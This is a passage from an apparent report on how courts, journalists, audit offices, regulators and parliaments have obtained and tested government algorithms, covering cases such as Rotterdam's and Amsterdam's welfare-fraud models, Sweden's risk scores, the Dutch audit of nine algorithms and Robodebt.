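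Colombia's Constitutional Court ruled in 2025 that the authorities had to provide access to the source code of CoronApp, the government's Covid-19 app. The National Digital Agency had refused a request for the code. Colombian law allows secrecy only if the authority shows that disclosure would cause a present, probable and specific harm that outweighs the public interest. The court found that the agency had not justified its refusal.

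This reasoning resembles that of Spain's Supreme Court, although CoronApp did not decide who received a benefit. It collected its users' health information, so they had reason to want independent experts to check what it did with their data. The Colombian case suggests that a requester can have a strong claim to a program's code even when the program makes no decisions about individuals.

The order came more than two years after Colombia ended its health emergency, too late to help people who had to decide in 2020 whether to install CoronApp. Researchers can still learn from the code how the app handled data, and use this when the government builds another one. BOSCO's applicants are better off in one respect, because the government still offers the discount and can correct future decisions.

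| Case | What outsiders could not see | Legal route | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BOSCO, Spain, 2025 | Source code | Public right to records | An order to provide the code, which Civio did not have by the end of 2025 |
| SyRI, Netherlands, 2020 | Risk model, indicators and data used | Review of the authorising law | The law lost its force, but the model stayed secret |
| Houston teachers, United States, 2017 | Equations, code and the data behind other teachers' scores | Affected person's right to reasons | A settlement that ended dismissals based on unverifiable scores |
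| Dun & Bradstreet, EU, 2025 | How the company reached a credit assessment | Affected person's right to reasons | A right to an explanation, with an authority or court to examine trade secrets |
| CoronApp, Colombia, 2025 | Source code | Public right to records | An order to provide access to the code |

The results in SyRI and Houston were probably easier to enforce than the order in BOSCO. A government can obey a ban by no longer using the system, and people are likely to notice if it keeps sending them decisions based on that system. To obey a disclosure order, officials have to find the right files, decide what to remove and hand over the rest, and they can delay at each step. But outsiders learn little from a ban about how the system was used in the past, and a ban does not stop a government from building a similar system under a new law.

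### Disputes that never reach a judgment

Only some disputes over public AI systems reach a court, so judgments are a poor guide to how often agencies withhold information or how often they are right to do so. A household that loses a discount on its electricity bill will rarely hire a lawyer to obtain source code. Civio had a lawyer, years of experience with transparency law and a reason to seek a precedent. Although Civio won, the Supreme Court made each side pay its own costs.

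The result can also change depending on when someone counts the cases. By the summer of 2024, the transparency council and two courts had all refused Civio access to BOSCO's source code. If Civio had given up then, the case would still look like good evidence that Spanish law protects source code. Other requesters may have abandoned equally strong claims after the first refusal.

Agencies can also release the documents or settle when their lawyers expect to lose, before a judge sets a precedent. The remaining cases may make courts look less helpful to requesters than they are, because the threat of a lawsuit has already produced the easy disclosures. Campaigners who sue only over systems with obvious problems make courts look more helpful, and a count of wins and losses can't separate the two effects.

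Judges also answer only the legal question before them. The Supreme Court ruled that Civio may check BOSCO, the Dutch court ruled that the SyRI law did not protect privacy well enough, and the Houston judge ruled that the teachers' complaint about procedure deserved a trial. None measured how often the system in question was wrong. Someone who wants to know how many households BOSCO has wrongly refused would have to test the program or examine a sample of its decisions.

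## Tests by journalists and researchers who obtained data or code

Suppose an agency uses a score to choose benefit claimants for investigation. Among the claimants who followed the rules, 8,000 are in group A and 2,000 are in group B. The score wrongly flags 400 of those in group A and 300 of those in group B. It also flags some claimants who broke the rules.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
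| Compliant claimants | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Compliant claimants flagged | 400 | 300 |
| Share of compliant claimants flagged | 5% | 15% |
| Rule-breakers flagged | 600 | 450 |
| Share of all flags that are wrong | 40% | 40% |

A compliant person in group B is three times as likely to be investigated as one in group A. Whether an outsider can discover this depends on what the agency hands over.

### What a tester needs to find the gap

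The agency's documents will show the gap between groups only if someone has already calculated it. An evaluation might report only that the score wrongly flags 7% of compliant claimants (700 / 10,000), which is true but hides the gap. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions had compared groups for a model that vets Universal Credit payments, and the Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained the department's assessment through a records request. The department found statistically significant disparities for every protected characteristic it analysed, including age, disability and nationality, according to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends 'discriminatory' AI model*.

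With trial inputs, a tester can submit the same invented claimant twice, once in group A and once in group B. If the score rises from 0.50 to 0.54, the model treats the groups differently. But the tester cannot tell how many compliant people this pushes over the threshold, because that depends on where the threshold is and what real claimants are like. The score might also stay the same because the agency left group membership out of the model, and the threefold gap could still exist if, for example, people in group B move house more often and the model counts past addresses.

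To calculate the 5% and the 15%, the tester needs real cases with their outcomes. Investigation files would supply the 400 and the 300, but the agency has to check a random sample to get the 8,000 and the 2,000, as with the earlier fraud score. The tester can then measure the gap, but needs the model itself to find out whether past addresses cause it.

The agency and its critics may still disagree about what the figures mean. The agency can point out that a flag is equally reliable for both groups, since 40% of flags are wrong in each, while critics can answer that compliant people in group B are three times as likely to be flagged as those in the other group. To meet both standards, with 5% of compliant people flagged and 40% of flags wrong in each group, the agency could flag only 250 people in group B and would catch 150 rule-breakers there instead of 450.

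### How reporters obtained Rotterdam's model

Lighthouse Reports (2023), an investigative newsroom, made more than 100 records requests in a dozen countries for the data, code and models that governments use to score people. Rotterdam gave it the most material. The newsroom published its findings with WIRED magazine in March 2023.

About 30,000 people in Rotterdam receive welfare. From 2017 to 2021 the city ranked them with a model built with help from the consultancy Accenture, and selected the 1,000 highest scorers, on average, for investigation. Some had to show bank statements, and others received home visits in which investigators reportedly counted toothbrushes.

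Braun, Constantaras and colleagues report in *Suspicion Machines Methodology* that they received the material in pieces over almost two years. The city first sent the source code for training the model, a list of variables, its own evaluations and a handbook for data scientists. After months of negotiation, it also released the trained model.

The city refused to release the training data, citing privacy, and instead sent a web page with a chart of each variable. When the reporters inspected the page's code, they found the real rows of data behind the charts. The city confirmed that it had disclosed them by mistake. The rows contained no names, telephone numbers or postcodes. After consulting privacy experts and lawyers, the reporters decided to keep the data until publication, and the city asked them to delete it.

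This was therefore only partly a success for records law. If the city had sent the same charts as pictures, it would have complied with the request just as well, and the reporters would have had the model but no data on real people to run through it.

### How the reporters tested the model

The Rotterdam model was trained on the results of past investigations. It consisted of 500 decision trees, each of which checked up to nine details about a person, such as whether the person was a woman. Each new tree corrected some of the errors of the earlier ones, and the program combined the results of all the trees into a score between 0 and 1. The 315 variables included age, language skills, time at an address and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance.

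The reporters used two tests. In the first, they scored the people in the training data and checked which groups appeared unusually often among the top 10% of scores. In the second, they measured how much a characteristic itself contributed to this pattern by making copies of the data that differed only in that characteristic. For gender, they made everyone a man in one copy and a woman in the other, then compared the scores.

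The results for parents show why both are useful. Parents' share of the high-risk group was almost 1.7 times their share of the data. When the reporters gave everyone one child and changed nothing else, the factor was only 1.09, so most of the difference came from other facts that tend to go with having children, such as having been in a relationship.

When only gender differed, the model flagged women 1.25 times as often as men. When the reporters changed all the variables on Dutch language skills together, it flagged people with poor Dutch 2.2 times as often as people with good Dutch. The effects of several such characteristics could add up, and the model flagged an invented migrant mother more than five times as often as an invented single Dutch man.

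Younger people scored higher, and age affected scores more than any other variable. Yet the model was trained on only 52 people under 27, when a representative training set of the same size would have included about 880.

Many people had the language code "0", which the city admitted it did not understand. The model still used the code, and people with it appeared unusually often in the high-risk group. An outsider who had read only the list of variables would have assumed that the variable recorded a language.

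### What the Rotterdam test could not establish

The reporters never received the outcomes of the investigations, so they could not calculate equivalents of the 5% and 15% in the invented example. People with poor Dutch may have made more mistakes in their paperwork, or past investigators may have examined them more closely. Results from randomly chosen files, broken down by language skills, would help distinguish between these explanations.

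The training data also differed from the city's welfare population. Investigators had found an irregularity in about half of the cases in the data, but in only 21% of a random sample. The reporters repeated their tests on synthetic data and with other thresholds and got mostly similar results, so the direction of the differences is fairly reliable, though the exact multiples are less certain.

Rotterdam's own evaluation found the model 50% better than random selection. If this refers to the share of investigations that found something, the model would raise that share from 21% to about 32%. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed one of the city's performance charts, called the model "essentially random guessing". Her description seems too harsh if the 32% figure is right, though about two thirds of the people selected would still have done nothing wrong.

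### Rotterdam's reply and the end of the model

Rotterdam accepted the main findings and replied that it had reached similar conclusions in its own tests. It had changed the variables four times without removing the bias. It now considered the language variables an unacceptable proxy for migrant background, although it added that some residents born in the Netherlands also have low literacy. The code contained a script for comparing groups, but the city confirmed that it had not used the script.

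According to the WIRED story, Rotterdam paused the model in 2021, after outside auditors warned of biased results and found that people could not tell whether the algorithm had flagged them. The Pulitzer Center, a non-profit that funds journalism, republished that story, but its *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) wrongly credits the 2023 investigation with eventually forcing the city to suspend the model.

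In 2023 the city was redesigning its scoring system and promised that the new version would be transparent and easy to explain, but it would not share any details with Braun and colleagues. Outsiders had received almost complete access to the earlier model, which the city no longer used.

### Amsterdam opens Smart Check to outsiders

Amsterdam began designing its own model, Smart Check, in 2019. Caseworkers decide which welfare applications need an investigation, and the city wanted the model to take over this first screening. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of its investigations, and avoid bias. Lighthouse Reports requested the code and documents in early 2023, and the city complied immediately. Lighthouse published its analysis with MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw in June 2025.

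Smart Check used 15 facts about an applicant, including assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. The city left out gender, nationality and age. It chose a type of model that lets people see how each fact affects the score, and trained it on 3,400 past investigations.

Data protection law kept the city from handing over individual records, so the reporters designed tests and the city ran them on its own data. The reporters received only the totals, which were counts of right and wrong flags by gender, age, nationality and parenthood, before and after the city corrected the model.

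The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The original model produced these results:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrong flags as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrong flags as a share of applicants who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
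| Wrong flags as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was harder on non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures, but harder on Dutch ones by the last. The city chose to equalise the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. On that measure, the model was also nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one.

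All four measures depend on what counts as needing an investigation. City staff decided that, and the city admitted that their labels were open to subjective interpretation. If the staff judged some groups more strictly, that would affect the outcome data as well as the model.

### Results after the correction

To reduce the bias, the city retrained the model with different weights on past cases. It gave less weight to cases in which a person with a non-Western nationality had needed an investigation, and more to cases in which such a person had not. It did the opposite for people with a Western nationality. On the same set of applications, the new model wrongly flagged people in both groups almost equally often.

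However, the original model had wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other applicants, and the correction widened that difference. The outside test found this problem, which the city had missed. A city spokesperson confirmed that the city's bias analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children.

In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 new applications, this time with real consequences. The bias reversed, and the model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than others. It also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and the investigations it prompted were hardly more likely to find a problem than those caseworkers started.

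A threshold set too low probably caused the extra investigations. More than half of the training cases had needed an investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The city could have fixed this by raising the threshold. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, and chance may have played a part. Suppose 800 men and 800 women applied, and the model wrongly flagged 100 of the men and 122 of the women. Even if the model treated men and women alike, chance would produce a difference at least that large about one time in nine.

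### Why Amsterdam dropped the project

Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023. He later told the council that he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm that had shown "enormous bias". Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, would have liked about another year of testing, but acknowledged that the city could not rule out that the model was discriminating. The city estimates that it spent about 500,000 euros, plus 35,000 for a contract with the consultancy Deloitte.

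Amsterdam ended the pilot of its biased program and went back to screening by caseworkers. According to the city's own analysis, the caseworkers were also biased, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often. The Pulitzer Center reports that the city promised to publish a study of its caseworkers' biases but has postponed it several times.

Some opponents had objected to the project regardless of its error rates. The Participation Council, a committee of 15 that includes welfare recipients, asked the city in March 2022 to stop the experiment because it affected people's fundamental rights. The committee also considered the algorithm disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Better test results would have weakened the argument about proportionality a little, but would not have addressed the objection about rights. The elected city council, which might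 have settled such a dispute, learned of Smart Check only in the month officials planned to start the pilot.

The public register describes Smart Check more favorably. In the Algorithm Register entry *Researchworthiness*, last changed in September 2025, the city lists Smart Check as out of use but still says that the model treats groups more equally than current practice on almost all sensitive characteristics and chooses cases better than staff do. The entry does not include the pilot's results.

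### Sweden's outcome data

Reporters in Sweden had data on outcomes but did not have the model. The Swedish social insurance agency, Försäkringskassan, used machine learning to select parents for checks when they claimed money for staying home with a sick child. From 2021, the agency refused almost every request for information about its risk scores. As an experiment, the reporters once asked for figures that the agency had already published in its annual reports, and it refused that request too.

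They eventually got data from the agency's supervisory body, which had used it for a 2018 report. It covered 6,129 investigations from 2017, of which the model had selected 5,082 and the agency had chosen 1,047 at random. Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden's Suspicion Machine* explains how the random cases could be used to estimate error rates. Among the roughly 978,000 applicants, they gave an estimate of how many people in each group had made no mistakes. These estimates correspond to the 8,000 and 2,000 in the invented example.

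Among people who had made no mistakes, the model selected women more than 1.7 times as often as men, and people with a foreign background 2.4 times as often as others. Also among these people, it selected those without a university degree and those with below-median incomes more than three times as often as others. The model selected only about 0.5% of all applicants, so the individual risk was small.

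The finding about women has the strongest support. Women in the random sample made no more mistakes than men, and the model was slightly more likely to be wrong when it selected a woman than when it selected a man. The measures conflict for people with a foreign background. Those who had made no mistakes were more likely to be selected than their counterparts with a Swedish background, but when the model selected someone with a foreign background, it was right 1.2 times as often.

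Försäkringskassan did not dispute the analysis. It argued that selection is not a disadvantage because a human investigator always makes the final decision. Yet it had a procedure for testing whether its models treated groups equally, and its only explanation for having one was that it had considered this appropriate. By the reporters' calculation, a model could select nearly four times as many women as men and still pass the test.

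Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, opened an inquiry in June 2025, and the agency stopped using the model about two months later. IMY closed the case that November because the processing had ended, without deciding whether the model had been lawful (*Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*, 2025). The agency told Computer Weekly that it had stopped in order to assess whether the model complied with the EU's AI Act. It had no plans to bring the model back, because employers now send it data on absences.

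Försäkringskassan still uses some risk profiles. Its *Öka förmågan att använda AI och ny teknik genom datadrivet arbete* (2026) lists one in operation for sickness benefit, which compares claims with employers' declarations, and a pilot aimed at deliberate fraud. The 2017 data covers neither.

### France's older code

Tests of the score used by CNAF, the French family benefits agency, had the opposite weakness, because Lighthouse Reports obtained code it could run but no data on outcomes. Testers could see how a change in a household's circumstances altered its score, but not how often inspectors visited households that had done nothing wrong. CNAF also kept the code then in use secret, so outsiders had to work with older versions.

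According to La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026), an internal CNAF study from 2025 acknowledged the algorithm's discriminatory effects. The study covers both the model introduced in 2018 and its 2026 replacement. The group's coalition obtained the study and gave it to the Conseil d'État, the court hearing the coalition's challenge to the scoring. This account of the study comes from the coalition, but an admission by the agency would carry more weight in court than its opponents' test of old code.

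Fifteen organisations brought the case after CNAF did not respond to their demand that it stop scoring recipients. In January 2026 the claimants expected a public hearing that spring, according to Solidaires (2026), a trade union federation that supports them. The case concerns the 2018 model, but the code CNAF published in January is for its new model, so La Quadrature du Net requested the 2018 model on 28 January.

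CNAF (2025) planned to calculate the new score using two models from January 2026 to March 2027, because a reform had changed how recipients declare their income. Each month the agency would combine the two models' scores, giving the newer model more weight over time. To reproduce a household's score, a tester would need both models and the weights for that month.

### Civio's simulators

In 2025 the Spanish non-profit Civio published simulations of two systems that people can try. One imitates VeriPol, software that Spanish police used to judge whether a robbery report was false by analysing its wording. Civio says the police stopped using VeriPol in October 2024 because it lacked legal validity, but it considers the software's unreliability the real problem.

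The other is a simulator of the Table of Risk Variables, which Spanish prisons use to decide whether to grant a prisoner temporary leave. Nobody has updated the table since 1993. Civio also analysed 250 court decisions to find out how the table affects prisoners.

A copy of a fixed table can match the original exactly, so a prisoner or lawyer can enter the facts of a case and check the official result. A program that has learned from examples, such as VeriPol, is harder to imitate. A simulation of it gives good evidence about the real program only if it handles words the same way and gives them the same weights. Neither simulator can show how often the police wrongly doubted a robbery victim, or whether prisoners with high scores are more likely to abuse their leave. That would again require records of real cases and their outcomes.

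### Why these tests are hard to repeat

Agencies change their models faster than outsiders can obtain them. Rotterdam retrained its model every year, and only 70% of the variables in its 2017–18 version remained in the version the reporters tested. The Swedish data was seven years old when the reporters published their results. Old data can still help people contest decisions from that period. But an agency can say that it has since improved its model, and outsiders cannot check this until the agency releases the new one.

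If Rotterdam had released only its source code and not the trained model, the reporters could have criticised the city's choice of variables but could not have calculated any scores, because the questions in the model's decision trees came from the city's files.

Privacy protections can also keep outsiders from seeing which people a system treats worst. The Swedish reporters received the data in five separate versions, each broken down by one characteristic, such as gender or income. They could not combine the versions, so they could not measure the error rate for women with a foreign background. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam, similarly warned that equal results for migrants as a whole in Smart Check could conceal discrimination against migrant women.

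Amsterdam's arrangement is the most promising way around the privacy problem, because outsiders can choose the tests without seeing anyone's file. Lighthouse Reports had to trust the totals it received, though it saw no sign that the city had altered them. The city also failed to reproduce some of its own earlier results, partly because it could no longer divide the data into the same training and test sets. Agencies could avoid this by storing a copy of each model with the data used to test it. They could also let an independent expert watch staff run the tests.

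Like other requesters, the reporters mostly pursued systems they already suspected of harming people, so these cases are a poor basis for estimating how many government models discriminate. Rotterdam and Amsterdam, which gave outsiders the most access to their models, had both doubted their systems enough to test or suspend them, while Försäkringskassan kept its model secret the whole time it was in use. An agency that is confident in its model, or has never checked it, may see little reason to let outsiders examine it.

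## Inspections by audit offices, regulators and parliaments

A national audit office has a legal right to see inside a government agency's systems, while journalists and researchers need the agency's cooperation, a successful records request or some luck. In Britain, the National Audit Act 1983 gives the head of the National Audit Office (NAO) access to any document he reasonably needs for examining how a department uses its money, and lets him ask for explanations. Australia's Auditor-General can make people answer questions under oath and can enter government premises. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) can sue an agency that withholds records.

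The Netherlands Court of Audit is an independent High Council of State with "unique and special powers to audit", according to its *Findings from the focus investigation on the use of AI* (2024). Its vice-president, Irrgang (2021), explained in a speech that it examines every year how each minister has accounted for spending, management and policy results. It can therefore examine an algorithm as part of its routine work, without waiting for a scandal.

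These powers mostly concern information, and an audit office usually depends on parliament to act on its findings. British law also bars the National Audit Office from questioning the merits of a policy's objectives. It could report that a fraud score wastes money, but not that the state should not score claimants at all.

### How an algorithm audit works

Auditors need a standard to test an algorithm against, and the Dutch government did not have one. The Netherlands Court of Audit therefore developed its own audit framework with many government organisations and tried it on three algorithms, as it explained in *Understanding algorithms* (2021). The framework covers governance, the model and its data, privacy, ethics, and general IT controls, such as limits on who can log in and change the program.

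For its next audit, in 2022, the court chose nine algorithms from nine organisations. It looked for systems that were in use, had a large effect on people or businesses, and carried a high risk of irresponsible use. It also wanted a mix of simple and complex programs from different areas of government. One of the nine pays rent allowance automatically if an application meets all the conditions, while an official reviews applications that don't meet them or are unclear.

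An auditor of such a program would start by reading the law, the specification, the privacy assessment, any contract with a supplier, earlier test results and the instructions for officials. Some faults are visible at this stage, such as a specification that still contains last year's income limit.

Interviews show whether people work as the documents describe. A manager may believe that officials reconsider every doubtful application from scratch, while the officials say they have five minutes for each and usually follow the program's suggestion. Auditors learn more if they interview managers, developers and officials separately.

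The auditor can then check access by comparing active accounts with a list of current staff and looking for people who have left. To check the results, the auditor can draw a sample of applications and work out each allowance by hand from the law. For a trained model, the auditor needs outcomes for each group instead. A joint guide by the audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom also covers how auditors can review a model's code and re-run it.

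The agency normally sees a draft of the audit report, corrects factual errors and replies to the findings. On 18 May 2022, the Netherlands Court of Audit published its audit and sent it to both houses of parliament, together with its annual audit of the ministries. The auditors can return later to check whether the agency did what it promised.

### The nine Dutch algorithms

The Netherlands Court of Audit found that three of the nine government algorithms it audited met all the basic requirements (*An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government*, 2022). One of the three decides automatically whether someone is medically fit to drive, so even a program with serious consequences can meet the standard. The other two match traffic fines to vehicle registrations and check benefit payments (*Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements*, 2022).

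Six organisations did not know which of their staff had access to the algorithm and its data. Weak IT controls were the main problem for the rent allowance, state pension and Covid-19 business support programs.

The police, the migration directorate and the National Office for Identity Data failed on several counts. The police did not check for bias in their Criminality Anticipation System, which forecasts where and when incidents are likely. The identity office had outsourced the software that judges passport photographs and could not itself verify that the software judged them correctly. The court warned that this could lead to discrimination, for instance if the software rejected good photographs of dark-skinned people more often, but did not report that this had happened.

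The six programs that failed, out of nine, did not necessarily make wrong decisions. A program can calculate every allowance correctly and still fail because former employees can log in and change it. The court also deliberately looked for risky algorithms, so the two-thirds failure rate can't be generalized to all Dutch government algorithms.

The minister responsible for digitisation promised to tackle the shortcomings. The court found the replies of the police and the migration service "particularly worrying" because they seemed to conflict with her intentions. It asked the minister in charge of both to intervene, but could not make them comply. The court also pointed out that switching a program off has drawbacks. After the Social Insurance Bank stopped using an algorithm for personal care budgets, its staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse.

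The court continued its work in 2023 and 2024 by examining algorithms in its annual audits of the ministries for justice, social affairs, defence and infrastructure. This is probably a better way to follow up than a single large study, because an agency that ignores a finding can expect the same auditors back the next year.

### How many systems were missing from the Dutch register

In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) asked 70 government organisations to list every AI system they were using, were trying out, or had tried in the previous five years. All 70 replied, reporting 433 systems in total. Of these, 120 were in use, 167 were being tried out, 141 had ended, and five had an unknown status. Only 22 of the 433 were in the public algorithm register, according to the court's full report in Dutch, *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (2024).

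So 411 systems were missing, but many of them did not have to be there. An abandoned experiment that never touched a citizen is no great loss to the register. The report does not break the 22 entries down by type, but it is possible to calculate the smallest number that could be missing from each group by assuming that all 22 belong to it:

| Group of systems | Reported | In the register, at most | Missing, at least |
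|---|---|---|---|
| All systems | 433 | 22 | 411 |
| Direct effect on people or businesses | 140 | 22 | 118 |
| In use | 120 | 22 | 98 |
| High risk, in use or on trial | 30 | 22 | 8 |

At least four fifths of the systems in use were therefore absent. The number of absent high-risk systems, which outsiders most need to know about, could be anywhere from 8 to 30.

Organisations often knew little about their own systems. They could not tell whether 42 of the 120 systems in use met expectations. They reported a risk assessment for only 132 of the 287 systems in use or on trial, and had none for a third of those they considered high-risk.

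The organisations also rated the risk of each system themselves, using the categories of the EU's AI Act. The court warned that they have an incentive to choose low ratings because high-risk systems must meet strict requirements. Three organisations with fingerprint-comparison software each put it in a different category: minimal, limited and high risk. They may have used it for different purposes, which can justify different ratings, but an outsider who saw only the ratings could not tell whether they had.

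This survey is weaker evidence than the audit of nine algorithms because the court did not check whether the answers were correct or complete. The survey also left out military and national security systems, and programs whose rules people wrote by hand, such as one that applies the law on an allowance step by step. If AI is defined broadly enough to include such programs, the true number of public AI systems must have been higher than 433.

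The count also included things few people would think of as government AI. The employee insurance agency UWV had reported ten systems in use, then removed three from its list. The three were AI components in ordinary office software such as Jira and Trello, and the agency had switched them off.

### What Dutch members of parliament asked next

UWV's correction became public because a parliamentary committee sent the government questions about the survey. The answers, in the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2024), arrived on 8 November 2024, about three weeks after the court's report.

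The committee asked why so few systems were in the register. The state secretary for digitalisation replied that many did not need to be registered, and that it was hard to estimate from the report how many required entries were missing. The reply is fair, but the government could have asked the organisations and made the estimate itself.

The state secretary's answer about the deadline was less satisfactory. According to the court, national policy required all AI systems with a significant impact to be in the register by the end of 2025. When the committee asked whether the government could meet that deadline, he answered that the ministries had promised to meet it for systems that the AI Act defines as high-risk. He only advised them to register the rest. The ministries' promise covers less than the policy required, and an organisation can avoid it by giving its system a lower risk rating.

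Members also asked for a complete list of AI systems at the police and UWV. UWV said that all four systems it used in its services to clients were in the register, and described the kinds of experiments it was running. The state secretary answered for the police, which had reported using 23 systems, by referring to the register and giving a few examples, such as searching images for objects. When asked whether he could force a ministry to switch off an undesirable system, he replied that he could monitor and coordinate.

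A written question can produce useful facts within weeks, but the answer depends heavily on who drafts it. The committee could not check either reply, and the audit office that might have checked them had not verified the survey.

### American and Australian audits

In a review published in December 2023, the GAO compared the entries in 20 existing federal AI inventories with the government's instructions and found faults in 15 of the inventories. Some agencies had left out required details, such as a system's stage of development, and two had listed uses that they later decided were not AI. The GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies. Its website shows the status of each recommendation, so anyone can see which ones an agency has not carried out.

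This method is good at finding mistakes in the entries, but it can easily miss systems that an agency never listed. The Dutch court's method is better at finding unlisted systems, but only those that the organisation knows about and is willing to report. Neither method would reliably uncover programs that local offices bought without telling headquarters. Auditors could look for these by searching payment records for software suppliers and then asking what each product does.

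In *Governance of Artificial Intelligence at the Australian Taxation Office* (2025), the Australian National Audit Office judged the tax office's arrangements for governing AI only partly effective. The tax office had 43 AI models in production in May 2024 and had not completed its own data ethics assessment for about three quarters of them. It agreed to all the auditors' recommendations.

The tax office's public transparency statement did not reveal that models lacked ethics assessments. The auditors could discover this because they could ask for the completed assessments and count how many were missing. A model without an ethics assessment may still be fair, and the only way to find out is to test it.

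The Australian parliament's audit committee reached broader conclusions that year in a report called *Proceed with Caution*. The report recommended a working group for the whole government and questions about AI in the annual staff survey, according to ADM+S. Staff surveys can show whether officials understand their tools, but they can't replace inspecting the tools.

### A regulator at the Dutch tax administration

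Data protection regulators can also compel access, and unlike most audit offices they can impose penalties. In the best-known Dutch case, the tax administration wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefits fraud and demanded large sums back. Newspapers and parents' lawyers had long suspected that nationality played a part, but the parents could not find out how officials had selected them.

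The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), can enter offices and demand documents, and the people it questions have to cooperate. It investigated the benefits office and reported in July 2020 that the office had used nationality as an indicator in a model that automatically scored applications for risk, and in searches for organised fraud. The office had also kept data on applicants' dual nationality that it should have deleted years earlier, and in 2018 it still held such data on about 1.4 million people.

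The AP concluded that this processing was unlawful and discriminatory, and in December 2021 it fined the tax administration 2.75 million euros. The investigation settled a factual dispute that parents could not have resolved from their own letters. But the model had been in use since 2013, so the finding came too late for most of them. The fine was mainly symbolic because one part of the state paid it to another. A deadline for correcting affected files would have helped the parents more, though the AP's decision strengthened their case for compensation.

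Regulators issue many more warnings than findings of this kind. Dutch News' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024) reported the AP's view that government agencies still widely used "ill-considered" algorithms that discriminate. The warning deserves attention because the AP sees many agencies, but it did not come from inspecting a particular system, and an agency can agree with it without having to change anything.

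An inspection can also end without an answer, as IMY's did once the Swedish social insurance agency had stopped using its risk scores.

### From a British audit to a minister's answer

The National Audit Office (NAO) surveyed British government bodies about AI in autumn 2023 and received 87 replies. It reported in *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024) that 32 of these bodies had deployed AI, in a total of 74 uses. Another 37% were piloting or planning it. The NAO did not count simple rule-based automation or AI built into other software.

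Only 15 of the 32 bodies always or usually identified AI uses at an organisational level before putting them into operation. The rest may well have had uses that headquarters did not know about and could not report, so the reported total of 74 uses was probably an underestimate. Only 30% of all the bodies had quality checks that explicitly covered the risks of AI.

The National Audit Office (NAO) found that departments did not widely use the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which the government had just decided to make mandatory. The NAO recommended that officials review compliance and consider whether they needed stronger means to enforce the standard. It also called for a review of the arrangements for independent technical checks of AI that departments buy.

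Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, which examines how the government spends public money, questioned officials in January 2025 and published its report, *Use of AI in Government*, that March. It took oral evidence from the two responsible departments and written evidence from industry, according to the lawyer Whittaker in *How is AI used in UK government?* The report has a chapter on obstacles to safe adoption, with a section on public trust. The committee warned that slow progress on transparency was putting public trust in AI at risk, according to LBC's *Out-of-date government IT systems ‘hampering public sector adoption of AI’*.

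The government replied formally in July and September 2025, and the top official at the technology department followed up with a letter in November, according to the Public Accounts Committee's list of publications. A committee has an advantage over a single member because it can summon officials, make recommendations and keep asking until it gets an answer.

Individual members of parliament got less information, as two exchanges on Parallel Parliament show. In April 2025, one member asked which language models the public sector used, and the minister, Feryal Clark, referred to the published records. In January 2026, another asked how many AI tools were in live use across central government. Clark's successor, Ian Murray, replied that no single mandatory reporting system counted them. The government still could not update the NAO's figure almost two years after the NAO's report.

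Murray also explained how the government enforces the transparency standard. Before a team receives money for a tool within the standard's scope, it must promise to publish a record. This is a sensible use of the government's control over its budget, but it gives officials no leverage over a tool that needs no new money, such as one that a supplier adds to software the department already has. Someone also has to check later whether the team kept its promise.

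Question 44419, tabled on 18 November 2026, raised the subject again. The minister answered that the government does not centrally track which models departments use. Plans for a central repository followed. If a model turned out to have a serious fault, the government would currently have to ask every department whether it was affected. A repository could show this at once if it recorded the version of each model, the tasks staff use it for and the AI inside ordinary office software.

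How useful the repository would be to parliament depends on who can read it. If it were closed, ministers could answer questions they now have to deflect, but members would have to trust the answers unless the NAO checked the entries. If it were public, anyone could compare it with the transparency records and ask about the differences.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing for answering questions in parliament, suggests that the minister refer to Canada's public AI register. The register gives members of parliament at least a list to start from, though many of its entries contain little information about errors or human review.

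### What compelled testimony revealed about Robodebt

Robodebt, the Australian program that demanded repayment of welfare benefits, ran from 2015 to 2019. It compared the income people had reported every two weeks with the annual figure in their tax records, and often spread that figure evenly over the year.

Suppose someone earned 2,000 Australian dollars a fortnight for half of the year and then lost her job. For the other 13 fortnights she received benefits and truthfully reported no income. Averaging her earnings over all 26 fortnights gives 1,000 dollars a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden 1,000 dollars each time she claimed. She then receives a demand from the program to repay money she was entitled to.

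The way the debts were calculated soon became public. Recipients, journalists and welfare lawyers criticised it from early 2017, and some tribunal members ruled that debts calculated this way had no legal basis. The tribunal did not publish these rulings, and the department neither appealed them nor changed the program. The public also didn't know what the government's own lawyers thought. When a Senate committee asked for the legal advice, ministers refused, claiming that disclosure would harm the public interest.

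The government gave up averaging in November 2019, when it conceded a test case in court, and later agreed to refund more than 700 million dollars. In 2022 a new government set up a royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel witnesses to testify and organisations to hand over documents. Its report came out in July 2023.

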